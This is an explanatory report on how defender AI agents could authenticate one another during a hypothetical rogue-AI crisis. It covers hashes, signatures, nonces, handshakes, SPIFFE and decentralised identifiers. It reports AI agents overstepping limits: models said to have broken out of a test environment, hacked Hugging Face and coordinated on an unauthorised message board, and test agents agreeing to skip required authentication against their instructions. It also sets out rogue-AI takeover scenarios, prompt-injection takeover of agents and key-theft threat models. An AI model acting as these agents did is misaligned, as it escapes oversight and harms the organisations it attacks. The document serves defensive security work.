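# Authenticating friendly AI agents to one another during a rogue-AI crisis

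## What defender agents would have to prove to one another

Authentication means proving to another party, usually over a network, that you are who you claim to be. People use passwords and passports for this, and computers use cryptographic keys. AI agents now need it too, because companies already let their agents deal with other companies' agents. An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools to run commands, read files, log in to services and exchange messages with other agents. Authentication is harder in a crisis where a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, attacks computer networks while agents from several companies and governments try to stop it. In this section, "the adversary" means that AI with all its copies and helpers. A defender agent works against the adversary under the authority of an operator,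 which is the company, government or other body that runs the agent and is responsible for it.

Suppose company A hosts computers for other businesses, and its defender agent receives a message, apparently from the agent of company B, a security firm. The sender claims that one of A's servers is passing the adversary's code to other machines and tells A to cut it off at once. If the claim is true, waiting lets the adversary spread, but if it is false, obeying means taking down a healthy server, perhaps one that holds a hospital's records, on the adversary's behalf.

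A's agent has to verify who sent the message, that nobody changed the server's name on the way, and that the message is not a replay, meaning a genuine message that someone recorded earlier and sent again. It also has to verify that B's approved software is running at the other end, since something else may have got hold of B's login. Finally, it has to verify that B's agent still works for B, because an agent with the right name and the right software may be passing on an order that the adversary planted in a document it was reading. Even an agent that passes all these checks may be wrong about the server, and A's own logs are better evidence of that than proof of identity.

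### Where the scenario comes from

Most of this scenario comes from two publications by the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. Both discuss a hypothetical crisis, since nobody has yet faced a rogue AI that has spread across the world.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice if a rogue AI threatened catastrophe. It considers three options: detonating nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground with an electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet, and using "tool AI", meaning narrow AI systems with little or no agency. It sketches two such tools. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would follow the rogue AI onto infected systems and remove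 it.

Vermeer thought tool AI was more likely to work than the pulse or the shutdown, but still called it highly speculative. His main doubt was about control. A tightly controlled hunter may lose to an opponent without such limits, but a hunter with as much independence as the rogue AI may become a second problem. He counted computing power in the hunter's favour, because defenders could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to rely on machines it had broken into. He ideally wanted the vermin to have a kill switch, but noted that the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. This is already an authentication problem, because a kill command has to work only for the right sender.

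A larger problem arises once there are two hunters. Such tools would break into machines, persist there and adapt, as the rogue AI would. If two governments each released one, the hunters would meet on infected systems, and each would need a way to tell the other from the rogue AI. Vermeer considered only what one country could do alone, so he did not address this problem. But he concluded that unilateral action would probably not be enough, and that authorities would have to rely on fast action with partners, planned before the crisis. Agents that stay inside their own operators' networks and exchange warnings, like those of A and B, are a more modest and probably more likely form of that cooperation.

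The other RAND source, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), reports on four runs of a role-playing scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025. Current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior national security advisers. In the opening turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later in game time, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched the attack and are spreading worldwide and taking over factories.

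The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated an attack by China as an act of war and moved to pre-empt China elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. They would have wanted a broad coalition against terrorists, preferably one that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The players saw that they could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, and they asked for a reliable way to trace an AI agent to its origin or owner. An adversary that could pass its agents off as Chinese would have had a fair chance of setting its two strongest opponents against each other.

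Tracing of this kind, called attribution, tries to identify whoever is hiding behind a hostile act, whereas the party being authenticated wants others to recognise it. Authentication still helps attribution, because the list of suspects gets shorter as more agents can prove who they belong to.

In every run, some players argued that AI attacks would require AI defences. Players in one run pointed out that the rogue AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the defenders would need a separate, trusted channel. These opinions, which informed people formed during a two-hour game, are decent evidence of what officials would ask for in such a crisis but little evidence of what would work.

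### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Standard cryptography solves part of A's problem well. The following is textbook material, and none of it is specific to AI.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash can therefore serve as a fingerprint for anything from a one-line message to the weights of an AI model, which are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

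A key pair consists of a private key, which the owner keeps secret, and a public key, which the owner gives to everyone. The two belong together mathematically, but working out the private key from the public one would take an infeasible amount of computation. To sign a message *m*, B's agent combines its private key with the hash of the message:

signature = Sign(B's private key, H(*m*))

Anyone with B's public key can then check the signature against the message. If someone has changed the server's name in transit, the hash no longer matches and the check fails. A successful check shows that someone with access to B's private key signed exactly this message. The signer may not have been B's agent, because anyone who can read an ordinary private key can copy it.

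A signature does not stop a replay either, since last week's order carries a signature that is still valid. Against this A's agent can use a nonce, a number used once. It picks a random number *N*, sends it to B's agent, and accepts the order only with a signature that covers both:

signature = Sign(B's private key, H(*N*, *m*))

A recording of an exchange from last week would almost certainly contain a different random number, or nonce, from the one in a new challenge. With nonces of 128 random bits, an adversary that had recorded a billion old exchanges would have a chance of about 3 in 10^30 that a new nonce matched one of them.

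A's agent must also know that the public key it has is really B's. It relies on a certificate, a small file in which a third party, the certificate authority, states under its own signature which key belongs to which name. A certificate is one kind of credential, which is a signed statement about an agent, tied to a key that the agent can prove it holds. The verifier, here A's agent, checks the authority's signature with the authority's public key, which A's staff installed beforehand. A key that the verifier accepts without further proof, as it does this one, is called a root of trust, and whoever controls it can certify any key under any name.

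### Four powers of the adversary

Each of these tools withstands some attackers and fails against others, so a design has to start from what the adversary can do.

The easiest power for the adversary to use is *imitation*. Without breaking into any system, it copies the name and manner of B's agent, along with whatever B has published about it, and writes messages that resemble the agent's. An agent that claims to be a defender agent but holds no genuine credential is an impostor, and a properly checked signature stops it.

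In *key theft*, the adversary copies B's private key and uses it to sign anything from its own machines. The signatures are all valid, so A's agent can notice the theft only if the key was supposed to stay inside a particular piece of hardware, or if B discovers the theft and announces it.

In an *agent takeover*, the adversary gains control of an agent that still holds its key, so the compromised agent has genuine credentials. The adversary may replace the model, alter the software, or use prompt injection, in which it feeds the agent text that the agent then treats as instructions.

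In a *voucher takeover*, the adversary targets whoever vouches for the agent: the certificate authority, the hardware maker, or the administrator at B who enrols new agents. This attack is probably the hardest to achieve and does the most damage, because the adversary can then issue credentials for as many defender agents as it wants.

Tests published in 2026 justify pessimism about key theft and agent takeover. In April, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. By the start of December, two models had beaten the institute's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a network with three separate administrative zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation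 for administrators, and no deliberately planted attack route. The models started on a machine with a network connection and no login, and had to recover the stored password hash of the research zone's administrator.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

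The models in this test were trying to obtain a credential, so it comes close to measuring key theft directly. An attacker with administrator access can usually also change what runs on the machines in the zone, including agents, and so is close to taking over those agents. But the test had substantial limitations. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Credential Guard, the Windows feature that isolates stored login secrets from the rest of the system, was off because it did not work well in the simulation. This is the most serious gap for key theft, since the test provides little evidence about keys in better protected storage. A router error also let the models forge connections that seemed to originate inside the network. AISI rightly treats this as a flaw in the set-up, but it is also a small example of imitation, because an apparent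 place of origin was enough to reach protected services.

Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

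The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, with more than 17,000 separate actions, which Hugging Face said no human attacker could manage. The article adds that Anthropic has disclosed intrusions into three outside organisations during a test. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also coordinated through a message board that nobody had authorised.

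These abilities are growing fast and will not stay with a few companies. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can complete with 80% reliability, measured in human expert time, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models had clearly exceeded that trend by May, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside any provider's control, trail the best closed models by four to seven months on AISI's cyber tests, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports. If the gap holds, open-weight models will match the Astra models some time in 2027.

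None of these tests involved a certificate authority, so the claim that an attacker could take one over is an inference. The same skills would presumably apply, and one success would undo every check that depends on that authority.

The more operators there are, the more likely it is that the adversary has compromised at least one. If each of fifty operators had a 5% chance of losing a key or an agent to the adversary, and the losses were independent, the chance of at least one loss would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. The 5% is invented for illustration, and losses would not be independent among operators that use the same software, because one flaw could expose many of them together. It is sensible to design on the assumption that the adversary will imitate defenders and that at least one key or agent in the group is compromised.

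### Identity, provenance, integrity and loyalty

The question of whether B's agent is "genuine" conflates four properties. An agent can have any one of them without the others, and evidence for one may be worthless for establishing another.

| Property | What A's agent asks | Evidence | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Which agent is this, and which operator answers for it? | A signature over a fresh nonce, with a certificate for the key | Key theft, voucher takeover |
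| Provenance | Where did its model and software come from, and who changed them? | Signed records from developer and operator, with hashes of weights and code | Takeover of whoever signs the records |
| Integrity | Is it still running the model, software and instructions its operator approved? | Remote attestation, a hardware-signed report of what a machine has loaded | Tampering that the report does not cover, takeover of the hardware maker's keys |
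| Loyalty | Does it still serve its operator? | Indirect only: its conduct, other agents' findings, a word from the operator's staff | Prompt injection, or a model that was misaligned from the start |

Evidence of a model's provenance doesn't establish its integrity. A developer can publish the hash of its weights and an honest history of how it trained them without showing that those weights are the ones now answering A's messages. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's training and intended use, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in operation is the one on the card. B's agent could also send A the right hash while running something else, because anyone can copy a hash. Something other than the agent has to confirm to A that the hash belongs to what the machine loaded.

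Loyalty here means only that the agent acts for its operator. A needs to know about this property most, but there is the least evidence for it. Otsuka and colleagues note that instructions can be injected, credentials stolen and tools abused without any change to the underlying model. A check of the weights would therefore find nothing wrong. They also point out that the same weights can give different outputs for the same input. A credential that establishes what an agent is therefore doesn't establish what it will do next.

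The Hugging Face attack shows that an agent can have some of these properties without the others. The attackers were OpenAI's models, so a perfect certificate would have identified them correctly, and a perfect provenance record would have traced them to a well-known developer. The adversary in a larger crisis could likewise be an unmodified model from a reputable company.

Otsuka and colleagues use "AI identity" in a wider sense, to mean the continuing relationship between what an agent is declared to be and what it is observed to do. In this sense, an agent's loyalty is part of its identity. The wider sense is reasonable for a company that can watch its agents for months. But A's agent has only one message and a few minutes, so it can observe hardly any conduct. It is better off using separate words for what it has checked and what it is taking on trust.

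### A literature written for commerce

Published work on agent identity deals with commerce and enterprise security. No system for authenticating defender agents in a rogue-AI crisis appears to exist, so most claims about one have to be inferred from neighbouring fields. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 academic, industrial, regulatory and standards documents, focusing on agents in finance, healthcare and corporate IT. They found that authentication was the most mature part of the subject, but that no standard covered an agent's whole life from enrolment to retirement. Practice lags behind the standards. The review cites figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are secret strings that give access to a service. When several agents use the same key, nobody can tell from the key which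 one is calling.

Inside a company, one administrator issues every credential and can withdraw it. In a rogue-AI crisis, no administrator would have that authority over both OpenAI and Anthropic, let alone over both Washington and Beijing. Each also has reasons to hide its weights, its software and its agents' instructions, which would prove provenance and integrity. There is some will to cooperate. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter that called for shared threat intelligence and tested playbooks, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. But sharing warnings would not give their agents a way to recognise one another.

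Defender agents also have little time to authenticate one another. If a shop's software can't verify a customer's agent, it can refuse the sale or call in a human, and little is lost. Delay is more dangerous for A's agent, because the attacker may need only hours to take a network. Vermeer argues that a crisis leaves no room to begin coordination from scratch, and this applies directly to keys. Operators that have not exchanged keys beforehand will have to do so over channels that the adversary may already control.

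A rogue AI also differs from a fraudster, who gives up when the fraud costs more than it brings in. The rogue AI may treat the authentication system itself as the target, and it may run on the same weights as some of the defenders. Otsuka and colleagues observe that anyone can copy weights and run many instances at once, so nobody can enforce that an agent is the only one of its kind unless it is tied to particular hardware. A copy of B's model could answer any test question in the same style and with the same knowledge as B's agent, but it would lack B's private key, B's machine, and whatever B's agent had learned since the copy was made.

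Defender agents may also lose their network connections. Vermeer's layered strategy would release tool AI and then shut down parts of the internet to keep the rogue AI from spreading and coordinating. Defender agents use the same internet, so any check that requires a live connection to a certificate authority would stop working if the shutdown cut that connection.

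## Names and credentials for AI agents

A certificate links a key to a name, so before company B can get one for its defender agent, B has to decide what the name refers to. This is rarely unclear for a web server, because it is one service at one address. An AI agent is easier to copy, reconfigure and split up. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four things its name could refer to.

An AI agent's name could refer to any of four things. The first is the *model*, meaning its weights, architecture and training record. The second is the *configured agent*, which is a model together with its system prompt (its operator's standing instructions), its persona and the tools it may use. The third is the *workload*, which is one running process on a particular machine under a particular cloud account. The fourth is *delegated authority*, which is permission to do certain things for a person or an organisation.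 Any of the first three can carry delegated authority.

### One agent copied a thousand times

Suppose B starts a thousand copies of its defender agent, one for each server it protects. The copies all run the same weights, so they are one model, and they have the same prompt and tools, so they are one configured agent, but they are a thousand workloads. If B's head of security allows ten of them to ask other companies to cut off servers, and the other 990 only to send warnings, the copies also have two levels of authority.

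Now copy 412 reads a log file in which the adversary has planted instructions, and it starts to work for the adversary. Its weights and the prompt B wrote for it have not changed. If all 1,000 copies share one name, either the model's or the configured agent's, company A cannot tell copy 412 from the others and has to trust all of them or none. With only the model's name, company A may not even be able to distinguish friendly agents from the adversary, which may run on the same weights.

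A's agent mainly needs to know the workload's name, the operator responsible for it, and what it is authorized to do. With this information, it can refuse copy 412 while still listening to copy 411, and it can reject a request to cut off a server if the copy making the request may only send warnings. The model's name is useful background because, if researchers discover that a model is vulnerable to a particular trick, A can be more careful with every agent that runs it.

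Authority must also not grow as it passes from one agent to the next. If copy 7 creates a helper, and *P* stands for a set of permissions, the rule is:

*P*(helper) ⊆ *P*(copy 7) ⊆ *P*(head of security)

Otsuka and colleagues call this scope attenuation. They find that OAuth 2.0, the common standard for giving software limited access to an account, handles one such step well, but that nobody has deployed a standard way to check several steps in a row. A can therefore verify that B authorised copy 7, but has no standard way to verify that the helper received no more access than copy 7 had.

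### An ID for each instance

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed giving an ID to each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session with one initial user and one history of interaction. If the user regenerates an answer, the new branch counts as a separate instance. An instance differs from a workload because one process can serve many sessions at once. It is a better unit than a workload for dealing with prompt injection, because the planted text sits in a session's history and may not affect other sessions on the same machine.

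The proposed ID contains an identifier, with one part for the system and one for the instance, and a set of attributes. The attributes can be anything that helps another party decide how to deal with the instance. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with a system card (the developer's description of the system), a database of past incidents, and the IDs of the instances that created this one or that it created. The deployer, the organisation that runs the system for its users, would issue the ID. A saved session would keep its ID when the user reopened it, and a fine-tuned model would get a new system identifier linked to the old one. Users could evade some of these rules, for example by pasting an old conversation into a new session.

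In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent malfunctions and disrupts several online services. Each service could block the agent's login, but the other services wouldn't recognize that login. With an ID, all of them could report the same instance to the deployer, which could shut it down. In another scenario, an agent creates helpers at several deployers to make scam calls, and investigators follow the links between IDs back to the original agent. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet providers anyway, so IDs might only save time. That time would be valuable to defenders who have only hours to stop an attack.

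An ID helps only if others can check it, and Chan and colleagues describe three attacks on it. An attacker could alter the ID in transit, forge an ID in the deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different instance. Encryption in transit protects against alteration, and the deployer's signature protects against forgery. To stop the reuse of a genuine ID, the deployer has to tie it cryptographically to what the instance sends. They leave open whether anyone should trust the deployer and whether the ID's attributes are correct. They note that, as of April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card.

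The paper recommended only limited experiments with IDs and would still let agents without an ID use ordinary services. A's agent could follow a similar rule and treat an unauthenticated message as a tip to check against its own logs, but never as an order.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses agent IDs alongside identity binding and certification. Identity binding links an agent to a person or company that can be held legally responsible. In certification, someone vouches for particular properties of the agent, such as the tools it can reach or how much it may do without human approval. The ID presents both kinds of information to other parties. It is useful only if those parties recognise it, so operators would have to agree on a format before a crisis.

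Both papers warn about theft. The 2024 paper describes an attacker's agent that impersonates another user's agent, so that the innocent user is blamed. Investigators should therefore not rely on an ID alone.

The 2025 paper adds that IDs can help attackers choose their targets. Anyone who obtains logs of an agent's activity can see how valuable the agent is and which services it uses often, and can then plant malicious instructions in those services. This is a serious problem for defender agents, because a public directory of their permissions would show the adversary which ten of B's thousand copies are worth taking over. A defender agent's public ID should therefore contain little information, and the agent should reveal its authority only to a party that has already authenticated itself.

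### Certificates for running processes

Companies already issue credentials to ordinary software on a large scale. One analysis that Otsuka and colleagues cite found 144 non-human identities for every human one in corporate systems, far too many for staff to enrol by hand. The review rates SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, as the most mature way of authenticating such software. SPIFFE is a standard for naming workloads, and SPIRE is a program that issues the credentials. The general procedure has nothing to do with AI:

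1. B's staff write rules in advance, for instance that a process started from a certain program under a certain user account may have the name "defender".
2. Each machine runs a small local SPIRE service. The machine proves to B's central SPIRE server which machine it is, for example with a signed document from the cloud provider.
3. When a defender agent starts, it asks the local service for a credential. It presents no password, so B does not have to hide a first secret on the machine.
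4. The local service asks the operating system which process is calling, and compares that process with the rules.
5. If a rule matches, the process receives a private key and a short-lived certificate signed by B's own certificate authority. It gets a new certificate before the old one expires.

Each of B's thousand copies thus gets its own certificate with its own key. Whether the certificates also carry separate names depends on how specific B's rules are.

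The main limit of workload identity is that it "authenticates the container and not the content", as Otsuka and colleagues put it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) make the same point about models in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, where they note that SPIFFE establishes which machine or container is running but not which weights. Copy 412 would keep renewing its certificate after the prompt injection. The procedure also relies on the operating system to describe the calling process accurately, and an attacker with administrator access can change what the operating system reports.

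### Keys that the agent holds itself

A second approach lets an agent or its operator create an identity without asking any authority. The owner generates a string, called a decentralised identifier (DID), and links it to a public key. The owner then publishes the key in a short file, the DID document, usually on a ledger. A ledger, such as a blockchain, is a record that many parties keep jointly so that none of them can secretly rewrite it. Anyone can look up the key and challenge the owner to prove possession of the matching private key.

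Anyone can create a DID, including the adversary. Ramil and colleagues assume that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost, which is the right assumption here. A DID on its own only shows that the other party holds the same key as last time. Any other information about that party comes from verifiable credentials, which are statements about the owner of a DID that a third party, the issuer, has signed. The agent stores these credentials and presents them when needed, and the verifier decides which issuers to trust.

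Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built and measured a system of this kind in *AgentDID*. The agent's controller, which corresponds to the operator, generates two key pairs. The administrative key can change the DID document, and the operational key signs the agent's everyday messages. The agent then applies to issuers for credentials. An issuer checks that the agent belongs to the controller, looks for a watermark (a detectable pattern that some models leave in their text) in the agent's reply to a prompt, tries the tools the agent claims to have, and runs benchmark tests. The issuer signs the agent's claims if the results support them.

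When two agents meet, the verifier sends a nonce. The other agent returns the nonce with its credentials, all signed with its operational key. The verifier looks up the other agent's DID to get the public key and checks the signature and the nonce. It also checks that every issuer is on its own list of trusted issuers, that each credential is about this agent, and that none has expired.

Xu and colleagues add two tests of the agent's current state. In the readiness probe, the agent must summarise a fresh text, fetch the date and compute a hash with its tools before a deadline. In the context check, both sides hash their record of the conversation so far, and the hashes must match.

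They ran 100 registrations on a test network of the Ethereum blockchain. One registration took 15.37 seconds and would have cost about $0.88 at average prices on the main network. Authentication took about 6.5 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the blockchain, and the readiness probe took about as long because the agents had to wait for a language model. The whole exchange took about 13.5 seconds, whether for one pair of agents or fifty pairs at once. That would be fast enough against an attack that lasts for hours. But a test of fifty pairs on one virtual machine is weak evidence of how the system would perform with the millions of agents they have in mind, and they did not test it against an attacker.

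The paper gives a security proof instead of such a test. The proof assumes that controllers and issuers behave correctly when they set up identities and issue credentials, so it excludes voucher takeover. It is also meant to cover an adversary that has corrupted some agents, but it treats a signature over a false context hash as a forgery. A compromised agent has the signing key, so it does not need to forge anything. It can keep a clean copy of the conversation, sign the hash of that copy, and act on the adversary's instructions. It would also pass the readiness probe, because it can still summarise a text. The two tests are good at finding an agent that has crashed or lost its memory, but would not find a compromised one.

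Credentials can also go out of date. An issuer tests the model when it issues the credential, but Ramil and colleagues point out that the owner of a valid DID could build a good reputation and then secretly swap the model.

### When the language model ran the procedure

In AgentDID, ordinary code carries out the authentication. In *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials*, Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues (2025) instead tried letting the agents' language models run the procedure. They wanted the models to judge claims written in plain language and adapt the procedure to the situation.

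The setup had two security domains, representing two organisations, with two agents in each. The software that launched an agent gave it a basic credential, valid only inside its own domain. The agent used it to authenticate itself to the domain's issuing agent, which gave it a richer credential that outsiders could check. The agent could then use this second credential to authenticate itself to an agent in the other domain. A system prompt described the steps in English. The models could not compute signatures themselves, so they called tools for the cryptography, but they decided what to do next and passed the credentials along.

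The paper reports tests of four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1. Each model ran the within-domain procedure 100 times in each of two software frameworks, and the cross-domain procedure 10 times. GPT-4.1 nearly always completed the cross-domain procedure. It also nearly always completed the within-domain procedure in one framework, but seldom in the other, although the prompts were largely the same. Agents forgot data they had already received, waited indefinitely for messages that never came, or disagreed about which step they had reached. In several cases, a model dropped a field from a credential or misspelled an attribute while handling it.

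The altered credentials did not harm security, because their signatures no longer matched and they failed verification. One other failure was dangerous. When one agent applied to another for a credential, one of the two failed to authenticate itself, and they agreed that one-way authentication was enough. The issuing agent then went ahead, against the instructions in the system prompt. If the unauthenticated agent in such an exchange were an impostor applying for a credential, it would receive a genuine one.

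The one dangerous failure happened without anyone trying to cause it, in a test plan that adds up to 840 runs for the four named models. Even at that low rate, an adversary that could retry freely would have a 50% chance of another such failure within about 580 attempts, and one that argued for the shortcut would probably need fewer. The agents sometimes made retrying easier by encouraging the other side to try again after a faulty message, although nobody had instructed them to.

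Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues caution that their results depend heavily on this implementation and do not show that the idea is fundamentally impractical. The models are also old, and newer ones would presumably misspell fewer attributes. Skipping a required check is a different kind of error, though, because the agents talked each other into it, and a more capable adversary would also be more persuasive. The researchers plan to move credential handling into ordinary code, and defenders should do the same. The model can decide whether to contact B's agent, but it should not be able to waive a check.

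### Stolen keys, unreachable issuers and strangers

A thief who copies the private key of a SPIFFE certificate can pose as the workload it identifies until the certificate expires, so a one-hour certificate gives the thief at most an hour. Short lifetimes protect against an adversary that takes the key and leaves, but they do little against one that stays on the machine and controls the process, because it can collect each new certificate as the agent would.

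With a DID, the damage depends on which key the thief takes. A thief can use AgentDID's operational key until the controller notices the theft and replaces the key in the DID document. Stealing the administrative key does much more damage. The thief can then enter a new operational key and lock out the owner, and also gains all the credentials, because they refer to the DID rather than to a key. B should therefore keep the administrative key offline, away from any agent. In the prototype by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, an agent's own key could also change its DID document, so a thief who copied that key would have gained full control of the identity.

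The approaches also behave differently when networks fail. A can check a SPIFFE certificate offline if its staff have installed B's root key, but B's agents need to reach B's SPIRE server for each renewal. If the server is on B's own network, it may keep working during an internet shutdown, but the certificate of any copy that loses contact with it will soon expire.

A verifiable credential stays usable longer because the issuer does not take part when the agent presents it. But A has to look up B's current key on the ledger, and a public blockchain is hard to reach during a shutdown. A could use a stored copy of the ledger, at the risk of accepting a key that B has since replaced. Short lifetimes and live lookups limit what a thief can do, but they also make the defenders more dependent on a working network. The defenders also need a way to announce during a shutdown that a credential is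 no longer valid.

Neither approach lets strangers trust each other. Two operators that use SPIFFE have to exchange root keys before their agents can authenticate each other. If fifty operators did this pair by pair, they would need 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 exchanges. DIDs make it easier to find a stranger's key, since A can look up B's on a shared ledger. But the key is of little use unless A also trusts an issuer that vouches for B. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues say there is still no settled way to find and appoint trustworthy issuers. They suggest adapting the European Union's eIDAS regulation, under which governments already share lists of trusted issuers for people and companies.

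Defenders would probably want to use the two approaches together. B could use SPIFFE inside its own network, where it controls the machines and can replace keys often. When dealing with other companies, B's agents could carry a credential from an issuer that all the operators had accepted before the crisis. With fifty operators, a single shared issuer would replace the 1,225 exchanges between pairs of operators, but it would also be the most valuable target in the system.

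### Standards at the end of 2026

Standards bodies are still working on what an agent's name should refer to. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which asked companies how they use agents and what worries them. NIST plans to use the answers to shape a demonstration project at its cybersecurity centre. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the premise is to treat agents as identifiable entities instead of anonymous automation under shared credentials.

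In its draft concept paper, NIST asked, among other things, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task, and whether it should depend on hardware, software or organisational boundaries (Hogan Lovells, *Shaping the future of AI security*). B faces the same choices with its thousand copies. The notice for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), mentions more than 600 formal responses. However, Otsuka and colleagues found no implementation guidance in the paper, and its questions are about agents inside companies.

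The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, discussed the same problem at its meeting in San Francisco in November 2026. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a joint session of the groups responsible for OAuth and workload identity. The session focused on a distinction that Flanagan thinks people have often blurred, between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running instance of it. In her example, an agent creates a subagent for part of a task, and it is unclear what a service dealing with the subagent needs to know. A separate session covered delegation and tracing what agents do.

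Flanagan is mainly concerned about privacy. Identifiers that let services link an agent's activities could reveal private facts about the person behind it, such as a medical condition or a search for a new job. Defender agents work for organisations, so their activities reveal less about anyone's private life, but the adversary could use the same identifiers to map which defenders work together and what they protect. An IETF draft that Otsuka and colleagues reviewed in April 2026 covered the life of an agent's identity more fully than other proposals, but its security sections were still unwritten. Operators that want their agents to recognise one another in the near future will have to agree on their own rules for naming instances.

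## How two agents authenticate each other and their messages

A certificate is public, so company B's agent can't prove its identity just by showing one. Anyone who has dealt with the agent could send a copy to company A. The agent must also show that it holds the matching private key, which an impostor lacks, without revealing the key. Computers do this in a handshake, a short, fixed exchange of messages before the real conversation. From here on, A and B are the two companies' agents.

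### A handshake from start to finish

The handshake below is textbook cryptography, simplified from the protocols that protect web traffic. A chooses the nonce N_A, and B chooses the nonce N_B. The two agents will use the numbers X and Y to compute a shared secret key.

1. A sends its certificate, N_A and X to B.
2. B sends its certificate, N_B, Y and a signature S_B to A.
3. A sends a signature S_A to B.

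Each signature covers both names, both nonces and both key numbers, and the signer's name comes first:

S_B = Sign(B's private key, H(B, A, N_A, N_B, X, Y))

S_A = Sign(A's private key, H(A, B, N_A, N_B, X, Y))

Without certificates, the adversary could present its own public key as B's in step 2 and sign correctly with the matching private key.

Without N_A, the adversary could replay an old signature from B, and without N_B it could replay an old one from A. X and Y could prevent this too if they were always fresh, but some software reuses them to save computing time.

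The names stop attacks that work even with fresh nonces. In a reflection attack, the adversary gets A to answer A's own challenge. A sends N_A to the adversary, which claims to be B. The adversary opens a second conversation with A, sends N_A back as its own nonce, and returns A's signature in the first conversation. If A and B have separate keys, the attack fails because A's signature does not match B's public key, but it succeeds if both ends use the same key, as B's thousand copies would if B gave them all the same one. Including the names prevents this because a signature from copy 7 to copy 8 cannot pass as one from copy 8 to copy 7.

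Omitting just the recipient's name from a signed message allows a man-in-the-middle attack. Suppose another defender agent, D, is compromised, and A contacts D on ordinary business. D contacts B, claims to be A, and receives B's nonce. D passes this nonce to A as its own, A signs it, and D forwards the signature to B, which accepts D as A even though D has stolen no key. If A's signature also covers the recipient's name, B sees that the message was meant for D and rejects it. Gavin Lowe found an attack of this kind in 1995 in a well-known protocol from 1978, so even experts can overlook a missing name for years.

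The signatures alone would authenticate only the opening of the conversation. The adversary could let A and B finish, then take over the connection and send its own orders. A and B therefore need a secret key for everything that follows, and they can agree on one in public by a method called Diffie–Hellman. Everyone knows a prime number *p* and a base *g*. A picks a secret number *a* and sends X, the remainder after dividing *g*^*a* by *p*. B picks a secret number *b* and sends Y, the remainder after dividing *g*^*b* by *p*. Both can now compute the same key:

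K = Y^*a* mod *p* = X^*b* mod *p*

With *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 7 and *b* = 3, A sends 17, B sends 10, and both arrive at 14. An eavesdropper could find the secret numbers here by trial and error, but not if *p* had hundreds of digits.

Diffie–Hellman does not show who sent X or Y. The adversary could replace both with a number of its own, and would then share one key with A and another with B. It could read, change and pass on every message without either agent noticing. The signatures prevent this because they cover X and Y.

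For the rest of the conversation, A and B attach a tag to each message *m*. They compute it from the key, a counter *i* and the message:

tag = MAC(K, *i*, *m*)

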